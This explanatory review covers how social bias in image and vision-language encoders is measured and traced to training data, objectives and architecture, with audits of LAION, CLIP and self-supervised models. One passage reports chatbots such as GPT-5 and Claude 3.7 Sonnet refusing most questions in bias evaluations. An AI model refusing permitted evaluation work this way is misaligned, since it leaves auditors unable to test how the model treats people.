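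Real photographs of male and female doctors may differ in ways besides gender. If the men have a stethoscope more often, a model could rank them higher for that reason. To avoid this, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023), in *SocialCounterfactuals*, used an image generator to make sets of pictures that differ as little as possible except in the person's apparent race, gender or build. Their collection has about 171,000 images. They searched it with neutral queries such as "a construction worker" and checked which of the 12 combinations of six races and two genders appeared in the top 12 results.

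For "doctor", four of the six models tested strongly favoured men, while CLIP returned slightly more women than men. None of CLIP's 12 results showed a Black woman, but 12 random picks from a balanced collection would also include none about 35% of the time, so it would take more queries to tell whether this reflects a bias.

The average scores also need careful interpretation. On the occupations the researchers set aside for testing, mean MaxSkew for race and gender was 1.02 for CLIP and 1.40 for another model, ALIP. Twelve images chosen at random from 12 equally common groups would also average about 1.0, because such a sample almost never includes exactly one person from each group. However, a model that ignored race and gender might score lower than this by returning whole sets of near-identical pictures, so the right baseline is between 0 and 1.0. ALIP's score is clearly above that range,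 but CLIP's is harder to judge. The researchers had also used CLIP to remove pictures in which it could not detect the intended attributes, so the test set isn't independent of CLIP.

### Testing hundreds of words

The 2021 audit of CLIP by Agarwal and colleagues assigned each face a label from a fixed list, and adding the label "child" changed the results for young people. Ranking faces separately for each word avoids this dependence on the other labels. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, using So-B-IT, a vocabulary of 374 words covering areas such as crime, health, occupation and religion. They took some words from earlier studies and chose others from GPT-3.5's suggestions, and they acknowledge that the selection has a Western focus.

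Hamidieh and colleagues put each word into a short caption, such as "a photo of a/an [adjective] person", and retrieved the 100 most similar faces in FairFace. They then calculated the normalised entropy of the groups in those results:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}p_g\ln p_g$$

Here $m$ is the number of groups and $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the 100 faces. An even split scores 1, an 80-20 split between two groups scores 0.72, and a set of faces all from one group scores 0.

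In a test of four versions of CLIP, gender bias was strongest for occupations, and racial bias was strongest for religion, politics and education. In OpenCLIP, a version trained on public web data, more than half of the faces for "homemaker" were Indian women. The version that other researchers had corrected for gender bias had the least gender bias of the four but the most racial bias. The correction may have caused this, but the comparison cannot establish it because the corrected version also used smaller image patches than the original CLIP in the test (16 by 16 pixels rather than 32 by 32).

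The researchers also calculated a standardised difference like $d(c)$ for each word, comparing one group with everyone else. In OpenCLIP, "terrorist" scored 1.05 for Middle Eastern people, "ambitious" scored 0.53 for men and "bossy" scored 0.60 for women. These are substantial associations with words that could harm people. But the highest-scoring occupation for women was "princess", at 1.09, which refers to a woman by definition.

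Listing the top word in each category can also suggest a bias where there is almost none. The top crime-related word for women was "abnormal", with a score of 0.02. The top political word for Black people was "populist", at −0.07, so their faces were slightly less similar to it than other people's. Readers need the scores as well as the words. An auditor should also separate words that refer to a group by definition from those that express a stereotype.

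### When a model exaggerates its training data

Bias amplification is the amount by which a model strengthens an association in its training data. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) measured it in a model that names the activity in a picture and the person doing it. For each activity, the paper calculated the share of pictures in which that person was a woman. For cooking, the share was 66% in the training labels and 84% in the model's output for new pictures, an amplification of 18 percentage points. Across activities, the share of whichever sex had more than half of the training pictures was on average 5 points higher in the output than in the training labels.

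As Dehdashtian and colleagues point out, a model that exactly reproduces the imbalance in its training data has no amplification. Such a model could show women in 66% of its cooking results and pass this test, even if its users would object to that figure. The measure shows how much training has added to a bias, but it cannot show that a product is free of stereotypes.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that the 2017 measure can also get the direction of an association wrong. In COCO, a set of everyday photographs that Zhao and colleagues had also used, men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure treats ovens as associated with men. But the dataset has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men are under-represented in oven pictures. The model made this under-representation worse by reducing men's share by 10 points, but the measure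 recorded the change as a reduction in bias.

The old measure also combines two kinds of mistake. For keyboards, the men's share rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the model's output. The model might have detected keyboards that weren't there in pictures of men, or labeled women at keyboards as men. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two mistakes and found that the model detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, but predicted "man" for 78% of the pictures with keyboards. The problem was the gender prediction, so correcting the object detector would not have helped.

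Their directional measure handles both problems. With $A$ for the groups and $T$ for the tasks, it is, as *DPA* (2024) prints it:

$$\mathrm{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at}+(1-y_{at})(-\Delta_{at})\right]$$

The value $y_{at}$ is 1 if group $a$ and task $t$ occur together in the data more often than they would if they were independent, and 0 otherwise. For the effect of group on the predicted task, $\Delta_{at}$ is the share of group $a$ for whom the model predicts task $t$, minus the true share. For the effect of task on the predicted group, $\Delta_{at}$ is the share of images with task $t$ in which the model predicts group $a$, minus the true share.

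Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a dataset are painting, and the model predicts painting for 36 of the women and 4 of the men. The share of women painting rises from 75% in the data to 90% in the predictions, so $\Delta$ is 0.15. The share of men painting falls from 25% to 10%, so $\Delta$ is −0.15, and the formula reverses its sign because men paint less often than expected. The average over the two groups is therefore 0.15.

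Wang and Russakovsky tested the measures by covering up the people in COCO images, which should reduce the effect of a person's gender on the predicted objects. The directional measure of that effect fell from 0.0009 to −0.0051, while the 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019. Much of the reported amplification came from an arbitrary cut-off. Zhao and colleagues' model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images when the true figure was 71.2%, and adjusting the cut-off to match the true figure reduced their measure from 0.040 to 0.001. Retraining a network from a different random start can also change its fairness scores even if its accuracy barely changes, so auditors should train several copies and report the range of scores.

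Counting one label at a time can miss information spread across many labels. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) measures leakage, which is how accurately a separate classifier can predict a person's gender from an image's labels. The researchers train this classifier once on the true labels, with random errors added to match the image recognition model's accuracy, and once on the model's predictions. If the classifier is more accurate with the model's predictions, the model has amplified the association between gender and the labels. They found amplification even after balancing the data so that each label appeared equally often with men and women.

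This is possible because balancing the labels does not balance everything in the pictures. Suppose handbags appear equally often with each sex, but the model gives a handbag score of 0.4 to women without one and 0.1 to men without one. Gender can then be predicted from the scores, even though it can't be predicted from the true labels. Leakage can detect this, but Wang and Russakovsky note that it uses all the labels together and so does not identify which ones are responsible. *DPA* combines the two approaches by training one classifier to predict the task from the group and another to predict the group from the task.

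### From features to finished systems

An association in the embeddings does not necessarily affect a product. Cosine similarity uses all the numbers in an embedding, while a probe that detects pneumonia may give almost no weight to the numbers that differ between men and women. This may partly explain why bias in the embeddings did not carry over to the downstream task in many of the studies that Lee and colleagues cite. A low association score does not prove that a product is safe either, because a search engine can turn a small average difference into a page of results showing only men.

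Testing the finished system has become harder because many chatbots that accept images refuse to answer questions about the people shown. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tried four existing bias tests, which include questions such as whether a person is a CEO or a secretary. GPT-5 refused 49% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%. A bias score based on the remaining answers is weak evidence of how the model treats people in other conversations.

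Hirota and colleagues gave models a FairFace photograph as if it showed the user, then asked them to do an unrelated task: write a story about an imaginary person, explain a technical term or answer exam questions. None of the models refused, but the stories differed depending on the photograph. For example, GPT-4o more often made the main character a mechanic for male users and a nurse for female users.

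The researchers scored these differences from 0 to 100, where 0 means the outputs don't vary with the user's group. The table gives some of the scores for gender.

| Model | Stories | Explanations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

These models are no longer the newest, but the results show that refusing direct questions does not remove the underlying associations. The exact scores are less certain, because even a model that ignored the photographs would score above zero by chance. If an occupation appeared in ten of that model's stories, those stories would be split evenly between male and female users only about a quarter of the time. Randomly shuffling the user labels and recalculating the scores would show how much of each score comes from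 chance.

The test also measures the whole system, not only the image encoder. A chatbot could recognise from the encoder's features that the user is a woman, then choose "nurse" because of what its language model learned from text. To find the source, an auditor could replace the photograph with a sentence stating the user's gender. If the stories changed as much as they did with photographs, the language model would be the more likely source, and correcting the image encoder's association with nurses would probably do little.

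Scores on one task were a poor guide to scores on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. With only 20 models, the highest of these figures is still compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. Even so, a model that writes unbiased stories may not explain physics equally well to everyone, and a general association score is not a substitute for testing the product's own task.

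## Tracing bias to the training data

An auditor who has measured a bias needs to find its cause, because different causes need different corrections. Training data can bias an encoder in four main ways. It may contain too few images of a group. It may show a group unusually often in certain settings, such as women in kitchens. The labels or captions may be skewed even when the pictures are not. If captions use the word "doctor" for 90 of 100 male doctors but only 60 of 100 female ones, 60% of the images captioned "doctor" will show men. Finally, the filters used to clean web data may remove images of some groups more often than images of others.

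Counting words in captions cannot separate skewed pictures from skewed descriptions. Both would raise the share of men among the images captioned "doctor".

### Changing a group's share

The most direct test of whether a shortage of images causes a performance gap is to train the same network several times, changing only the mix of people in the training images. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) did this with close-up photographs of skin lesions in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They cite a 2020 chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues as earlier evidence that models do worse for under-represented groups.

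The researchers made seven training sets, ranging from only men to only women. The sets were the same size, and each had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and equal numbers of patients above and below 60. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data and always tested on equal numbers of men and women. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one.

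When at least 95% of the training images came from men, the standard network did much better for men. When all of them came from women, it did better for women, but by a smaller margin. With an even split, or with 75% or 95% women, it did about equally well for both. A 5% share, about 180 of the roughly 3,500 training images, was enough to prevent a gap when the minority were men but not when they were women, so a group's share alone does not predict how well a network will perform for it.

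Age followed a different pattern. The network did best for people aged 50 or under and generally worse for each older band, even when it trained mostly on older patients. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles and pigment changes hide the signs of disease in older skin. If so, balancing the ages in the training data will not close the gap. But the training set with mostly older patients had 2,348 images and the one with mostly younger patients had 4,740, so the experiment changed both the mix of ages and the amount of data.

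The researchers ran no significance tests, and the gaps between the sexes were smaller on two outside collections. They also cite a study by Sies and colleagues, which found no significant gap between the sexes in a commercial product trained on over 150,000 images, mostly of men. The number of images from a group may therefore matter more than the group's share of the training data.

### The people in LAION-400M

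Retraining a model like CLIP many times is far more expensive, so researchers mostly study its training data without altering it. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web, which volunteers and companies have used to train open versions of CLIP. It had no demographic labels until *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* added them for the people in the images. LAION distributes the images only as web addresses, so the paper covers the 91% that its team downloaded in September 2022.

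A detection program drew boxes around 277 million apparent people. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three models that accept images and text then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". The team trained a classifier on 100,000 boxes, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used it to label the rest. The team used a similar method for seven racial or ethnic groups, but first searched the captions for related countries and terms to find enough examples of each group.

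The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. Those were relatively easy cases, because the three models had agreed on most of them, and the classifier's accuracy was 90% to 95% on two other collections. To check the racial labels, two people labelled 648 images. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and 0.654 between the two people. If the seven groups and "unclear" were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and these values would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of the images. The classifier therefore agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other. But people disagree so often that the shares of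 easily confused groups, such as Latino and Middle Eastern people, are rough estimates.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear racial label.

The team then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. In the matching images, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset. The share of Black people was 51% higher, and that of Middle Eastern people was 206% higher, or about three times its usual level. The shares of white and East Asian people were 22% lower. Among captions that a word-scoring program classed as positive or negative, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The highest figure for any racial group was 40%, for Middle Eastern people.

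These counts do not show each person's role, since a caption about a crime may accompany a picture of a police officer or a victim. The figure for Middle Eastern people may also be too high. The classifier learned that category from images whose captions contained related words, and if many of these were news photographs of wars, it may have learned to treat signs of conflict as signs of ethnicity.

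The dataset also has a cultural skew. The team had a model describe each person and looked for topics that were unusually common for each group. These included weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, and markets and food for Southeast Asian people. The topics for white people included general ones such as health, pregnancy and flowers, which the team interprets as a sign that white people are the default in the dataset. Some of these links may come from the model that wrote the descriptions.

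### How well the data predicts the model's bias

To connect the data with the models, the team used more than 2,600 words for occupations, roles and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, it took the captioned images that showed only men or only women and calculated the share that showed women. It compared this share with $d(c)$, the standardised measure of how strongly CLIP associates a word with women or men. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the team generated 100 pictures per word and used the share that showed women in place of $d(c)$.

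The comparison used a straight line that predicts a model's bias on each word from the share in the data. $R^2$ measures how well the line fits:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat y_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar y)^2}$$

$y_c$ is the model's bias for word $c$, $\hat y_c$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar y$ is the average bias over all the words. For a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was between 0.57 and 0.71 on the longer word list, and was highest when the test images came from LAION-400M. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which were trained on parts of a larger LAION collection, $R^2$ was 0.63 and 0.64.

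The team summarises this as predicting 60% to 70% of the gender bias, which is easy to misread. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for, not the share of the bias that comes from the data. Suppose women appear in 20%, 50% and 80% of the images for three words, and a model's association scores for those words are −0.3, 0 and 0.3, where negative scores mean an association with men. The scores fit a line perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1. Scores of −1.3, −1.0 and −0.7 would also give an $R^2$ of 1, although that model associates every word with men.

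A high $R^2$ does not prove that co-occurrence causes the bias. Words that mostly appear with women may also appear with particular clothes, settings or other words, and the model could learn the association from those. Causation is plausible because CLIP's training makes the embeddings of matching images and captions more similar. Testing it would require changing how often words and groups occur together, retraining the model and measuring the bias again. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came closer to such a test with experiments in which balanced data changed CLIP's association bias only gradually.

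Some of the unexplained 30% to 40% is probably noise, and training did not necessarily add the rest. When a word has 100 images that each show only men or only women, the measured share of women can easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low, as it can with 100 generated images. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

The team's results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with images of people who were not white. If a group makes up 2% of the people in a dataset, a word with 100 images will have about two that show someone from that group. The inconclusive results are therefore not evidence that models don't learn racial bias from their data.

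### Whether more data helps

A larger dataset contains more images of every group, but studies of OpenCLIP have produced conflicting results on whether this reduces bias. OpenCLIP is a family of public models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en, which has 2.3 billion English image-text pairs.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) first ran a text classifier on 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. The share classed as hateful, targeted or aggressive rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. Chance cannot explain the difference, but it amounts to only about five more captions in every 10,000. The classifier also makes mistakes, such as flagging a joke about burning a pair of trousers.

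They then had models label 597 studio portraits, with "human being" and seven offensive labels as the options. A large model (ViT-L/14) labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal" when trained on the smaller dataset and 77% when trained on the larger one. For Black women, the figure rose from 21% to 41%.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite effect in smaller models. With more data, "criminal" labels for Black and Latino men rose by 65% and 69% in large models but fell by 20% and 47% in small ones. These figures are probably percentage points, since the 2023 study found an increase of 63 points for Black men. The researchers warn that other choices of labels, such as a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse the results.

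In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) measured the relative gap between groups instead. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is (12 − 8)/8, or 0.5. They used FairFace, a collection of face photographs, and PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices. The table gives their results for crime labels, with OpenAI's original CLIP for comparison.

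| Skew in crime labels | CLIP, 400M pairs | OpenCLIP, 400M pairs | OpenCLIP, 2B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, small model, FairFace | 1.19 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Gender, small model, PATA | 1.09 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| Gender, large model, FairFace | 0.23 | 2.18 | 2.65 |
| Gender, large model, PATA | 0.20 | 3.10 | 1.24 |
| Race, small model, FairFace | 1.81 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Race, small model, PATA | 3.59 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
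| Race, large model, FairFace | 5.28 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| Race, large model, PATA | 1.54 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

Al Sahili and colleagues write that more data made every measure worse for OpenCLIP, but in their table the skew rose in six comparisons and fell in two. Their abstract also says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's reduced gender skew and increased racial skew. But in the table, with 400 million pairs, LAION's data gave higher gender skew in three of four comparisons and lower racial skew in three of four.

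The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. The 2024 study counted how often models used the label "criminal", whereas the skew compares groups. On FairFace, the small model's share of crime labels fell from 6% to 5% with more data, while its gender skew more than doubled. The studies also used different lists of labels and different photographs. The large OpenCLIP model trained on 2 billion pairs gave crime labels to 3% of the FairFace photographs, while a model of the same size and training data labelled 77% of the Black men in the studio portraits "criminal".

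The OpenCLIP models also differed in more than dataset size. LAION's developers loosened a quality filter for the larger dataset, and the models trained on it saw more examples. Their file names record 32 to 34 billion, compared with about 13 billion for models that made 32 passes through the smaller dataset's 400 million pairs. These comparisons therefore cannot isolate the effect of size, but they do show that nobody should assume a larger dataset will reduce bias.

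The choice of dataset seems to matter more consistently than dataset size. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues studied 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and found that the training data predicted the associations in a model's embeddings. With so many models, one unusual training run cannot explain the result. But datasets differ in source, filtering, language and size at once, so this kind of comparison does not show which of these is responsible.

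### Filters and languages

LAION's developers used OpenAI's CLIP to check whether captions matched their images. They dropped pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.30 for LAION-400M and below 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. Such a filter could pass CLIP's associations on to the new dataset. Suppose a web crawl contains equal numbers of correctly captioned pictures of female and male nurses. If CLIP associates nurses with women, 60% of the women's pictures might pass the filter but only 40% of the men's, and men's share would fall from 50% to 40%. None of the LAION studies described here measured whose images the filter removed, so this remains a plausible but unproven cause of bias.

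Filters can also miss content they are meant to remove. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane et al., 2023) reports that filtering image-text pairs by how explicit the image is leaves some hateful captions in the data, even with strict settings.

Keeping only English captions removes many pictures posted by people outside English-speaking countries. Al Sahili and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pouget and colleagues as evidence that this creates cultural and socioeconomic blind spots. Adding captions in other languages may not be enough. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) compared LAION-2B-en with its multilingual counterpart, LAION-2B-multi. The latter was only slightly more racially diverse and had an even larger majority of men.

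A model that accepts many languages can also have different biases in each. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tests three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. One of them, NLLB-CLIP, combines CLIP's unchanged image encoder with a new text encoder trained on 106,000 English captions machine-translated into 201 languages. On the same FairFace photographs, NLLB-CLIP's gender skew in crime labels ranged from 0.02 in Xhosa to 2.12 in Slovenian. The image embeddings were identical in every language, so the differences must come from the text encoder or the wording of the labels. The researchers translated the labels with a language model and had only some of the translations checked.

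Their more general conclusions are doubtful because the text doesn't match the tables. They write that all three models had more gender bias in English than the English-only originals, and give NLLB-CLIP's gender skew for crime as 2.58. But in their detailed table, 2.58 is its racial skew, and its gender skew is 0.07, far below the 1.19 of the original CLIP of the same size. They also write that grammatical gender increases the bias. They report an average gender skew for M-CLIP of 2.47 in three gendered languages (Spanish, French and a Slavic language) and 0.06 in three genderless ones (Turkish, Persian and Finnish). But the FairFace figures in the table average 0.11 for the gendered languages and 0.51 for the genderless ones. The safest lesson is to test a product in every language it supports.

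### Auditing a dataset

An audit of a dataset starts by labelling the people in a random sample. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled about a million web addresses from the two LAION collections, downloaded the 464,161 images that were still available, and found 79,902 usable faces. With so many faces, chance error was at most about half a percentage point in either collection. But one classifier labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and another labelled over 70%. Mistakes that are equally common for both sexes pull a measured share towards 50% and cannot produce such a large difference between two accurate classifiers, so at least one classifier must have favoured one sex. Labelling a few hundred of the images by hand would help to show which one, and would be a better use of time than enlarging the sample.

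The auditor then compares each group's share with a target. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used an equal split among six racial groups, about 16% each. By that standard, white people were heavily over-represented, with 50% to 60% of the faces. A hospital might instead choose the mix of its own patients. The target determines which groups count as under-represented, so the auditor should state and justify it.

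The next step is to check which groups and concepts occur together more often than expected. Let $p_g$ be a group's share of the images, $p_y$ the share that show a concept, and $p_{gy}$ the share that show both. When $p_{gy}$ is higher than expected, Ducher's Z compares the excess with the largest possible excess:

$$Z=\frac{p_{gy}-p_g\,p_y}{\min(p_g,p_y)-p_g\,p_y}$$

If 60% of the faces are male and 10% look angry, we would expect 6% to be angry men if gender and expression were unrelated, and at most 10% could be. If 8% are angry men, $Z$ is (8 − 6)/(10 − 6), or 0.5. A similar formula gives values down to −1 for pairs that are rarer than expected. In the LAION sample, $Z$ was 0.42 for men and anger and 0.19 for women and happiness. However, the expressions were labelled by a classifier that was 66% accurate on its own test set and may be more likely to label a face as angry if it is a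 man's. An auditor should have people check some of the images behind any strong association, and read the captions to see whether the pictures or the descriptions are skewed.

Finally, the auditor should find out what the filters removed. This is easiest for developers, who can save a random sample of the data before each filter, label it in the same way, and compare how often each group's images pass. Outsiders usually have only the images that passed. For LAION, they would have to rerun the filters on Common Crawl, the web archive it came from. Broken links also remove images. Under half of those in the 2026 sample were still available, and if pictures of some groups disappear from the web faster than others, the sample will show a different mix of people from the data the models were trained on.

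## Tracing bias to the training objective and the architecture

Encoders trained on the same pictures can have different biases, so the data cannot be the whole explanation. Developers also choose a training objective (the task whose errors the training reduces) and an architecture (the type, number and arrangement of the network's layers). Researchers test how much these choices matter by keeping the pictures the same and changing the objective or the architecture.

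### How average loss favours shortcuts

Training usually reduces the average loss, where the loss on an image is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. If group $g$ makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the images and has an average loss of $L_g$, the total is:

$$L=\sum_g \pi_g L_g$$

A small group has little influence on this total. Suppose 95% of the images have an average loss of 0.10 and the other 5% have an average loss of 1.0, for a total of 0.145. A change that halves the majority's loss to 0.05 and raises the minority's to 1.9 lowers the total to 0.1425, so it counts as an improvement.

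This makes it easy for a network to rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this called Waterbirds, in which a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the 4,795 training images, about 95% of waterbirds are over water and the same share of landbirds are on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land. A network that used only the background would score about 95% on such images and get every exception wrong.

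The standard version with people uses CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, and the network has to predict whether the person has blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, about 2% of all the images of men. A network that labelled every woman correctly and every man "not blond" would be wrong on less than 1% of the training images, but it would mislabel every blond man.

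Networks tend to learn the simpler cue first, even when a harder one is more reliable. Suppose a model adds up two weighted cues. The background cue is 1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 95% of images. The shape cue is only 0.2 or −0.2, because shape is harder to detect, but it always agrees with the label. At the start of training, each weight grows in proportion to the average product of its cue and the label. That average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for the background and 0.20 for the shape. The background's weight therefore grows 4.5 times as fast, and because its values are also five times as large, its effect on the answer grows 22.5 times as fast. Once the model is confident about the 95%, those images barely affect the weights, so it learns about shape mostly from the few exceptions.

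Real networks are more complicated, but the same thing happens in them. Early layers can detect a large patch of blue, while detecting the outline of a duck takes several layers. The architecture partly determines which features are simple, which is one way it could affect bias.

A large network can also reduce its loss on the exceptions by memorising them. It might learn to recognise one waterbird picture by a branch in the corner, which does not help it classify any other picture. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, and these classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including the exceptions. On new images, the networks' accuracy was 97.3% overall but only 60.0% for the worst group. On CelebA, accuracy was at least 99.9% for every group in training, but on new images it was 94.8% overall and 41.1% for the worst group. Measuring worst-group accuracy on the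 training images would therefore not have revealed the problem.

### Same pictures, different objectives

Self-supervised training uses no human labels, but its objective still determines which features are useful. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) compared 11 self-supervised encoders with the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training images (ImageNet), running 39 image association tests on each, including one on gender and careers.

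Encoders trained to match altered views of the same picture generally had the most associations, with 8 to 12 each at a significance threshold of 1%. An encoder trained to sort pictures into clusters had two, and one trained to recognize a picture's orientation had none. Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that matching views pulls similar-looking pictures together even when the similarity is incidental. Comparing five view-matching encoders with five others gave a p-value of 0.045, which is moderate evidence for a general rule. A clear exception was an encoder trained to predict where one patch of a picture lies relative to another, which had some of the most associations despite being among the least accurate.

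Brinkmann and colleagues compared view-matching encoders with encoders that learn to reconstruct images, and found fewer significant associations in the view-matching ones. This does not contradict the earlier study, which included no reconstruction encoders. But the difference was small. In their table of 15 tests, the average absolute effect size is 0.61 to 0.64 for the three view-matching encoders and 0.68 to 0.78 for the three reconstruction encoders. With three of each, all the view-matching encoders would have lower averages than all the reconstruction encoders one time in 20 by chance alone. One of the view-matching encoders was also trained on a smaller version of ImageNet than the rest.

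Some of that difference may reflect brightness more than social meaning, as with iGPT's skin tone result. All three reconstructing encoders associated light skin with pleasant pictures (effect sizes of 0.96 to 1.31), while all three view-matching encoders had negative scores. Brinkmann and colleagues found similar numbers of associations in the early layers of both kinds of encoder. Many of these involved skin tone and weight, and they link them to pixel brightness. In the later layers, the number fell only in the view-matching encoders.

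ViT-DINO and ViT-MAE also learned opposite associations from the same images, as BEiT and ViT-MAE did. On the test that compares European Americans and Native Americans on pleasantness, ViT-MAE scored −1.15 and ViT-DINO 0.84. Brinkmann and colleagues name ViT-MoCo in their text as the encoder that disagrees with ViT-MAE, but its score in their table is also negative.

Other associations, such as the one between thin people and pleasantness, appeared in all six encoders. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the consistent ones to the training data. The test pictures are another possible source, because they were the same for every encoder. Sirotkin and colleagues ran the tests on an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights, and it too appeared to have many associations. For 13 of these, they scrambled the pixels of the pictures for one pair of concepts, such as weapons and tools. Eleven of the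 associations remained, though scrambling preserved only the pictures' colours and brightness. An auditor should therefore test an untrained copy of the network first, and distrust any association that it shares with the trained one.

### Larger networks and edited pictures

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased, based on three sizes each of iGPT and ViT-MAE. In iGPT, the average effect size fell from 0.78 to 0.64 to 0.53. In ViT-MAE, it went from 0.74 to 0.76 to 0.63, and about two thirds of the final drop came from the test on body weight. The association of men with careers and women with family rose from 0.22 to 0.44 in iGPT and stayed near 0.55 in ViT-MAE, which gives no reason to expect a larger model to fix it.

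They also tested whether edited pictures could weaken the career association. They used software to caption ImageNet pictures, swapped words such as "man" and "woman" in the captions, and used an image generator to repaint the person to match. This produced 159,393 new pictures. They gave some trained encoders one extra pass through the new pictures and trained others from scratch on the old and new pictures together. They used CIFAR-10, a simple test of object recognition, to check whether the features had become less useful.

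| Encoder and training | Career association, before → after | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BEiT, extra pass | 0.65 → 0.45 | 87.5 → 84.8 |
| ViT-MoCo, extra pass | 1.41 → 1.39 | 95.1 → 95.1 |
| ViT-MAE, extra pass | 0.59 → 0.64 | 89.6 → 89.6 |
| ViT-MoCo, from scratch | 1.25 → 1.04 | 90.4 → 90.9 |
| ViT-MAE, from scratch | 0.50 → 0.55 | 82.9 → 71.2 |

The same pictures weakened the association in two encoders and slightly strengthened it in the third. The increases of 0.05 may be noise, because the table gives only one result per setting and no range over repeated runs. The fall of nearly 12 points in ViT-MAE's accuracy is less likely to be noise and suggests that something went wrong in that run. Even so, the results don't justify assuming that a change to the data will have the same effect under every objective.

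### Separating data, objective and size

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, come closest to comparing the effects of data, objective and size on one scale. At Meta, they trained encoders called SEER on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram pictures, using SwAV, a self-supervised method. For comparison, they trained the same network on ImageNet, once with SwAV and once with the class labels.

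One of their tests matched each face photograph from Casual Conversations with the most similar face in another collection. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which both people had the same gender label.

| Training images and objective | Network | Women | Men | Gap (points) | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, class labels | smaller | 67.5 | 91.8 | 24 | 58.2 |
| ImageNet, SwAV | smaller | 62.1 | 93.0 | 31 | 50.3 |
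| Instagram, SwAV | smaller | 86.7 | 96.1 | 9 | 78.2 |
| Instagram, SwAV | larger | 93.9 | 95.8 | 2 | 90.3 |

Replacing the class labels with SwAV widened the gap by 7 points, switching from ImageNet to Instagram pictures narrowed it by 22, and enlarging the network narrowed it by another 7. The data therefore had the largest effect, but the Instagram set was also hundreds of times larger, so the comparison does not show whether variety or quantity helped. The test also favours encoders that represent gender clearly. An encoder that ignored gender would match only about half of the women with women in a balanced collection, though many people would consider ignoring gender an advantage.

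The objective mattered more in a test of harmful labels. Goyal and colleagues trained all the encoders further to predict a set of labels. The encoder first trained on ImageNet's class labels then gave non-human labels such as "ape" or "swine" to 6.0% of the lighter-skinned women. The figure was 0.2% for SwAV trained on the same images and 0.6% for SwAV trained on Instagram pictures with the same network. From this test alone, a developer would conclude that the choice of pictures hardly mattered.

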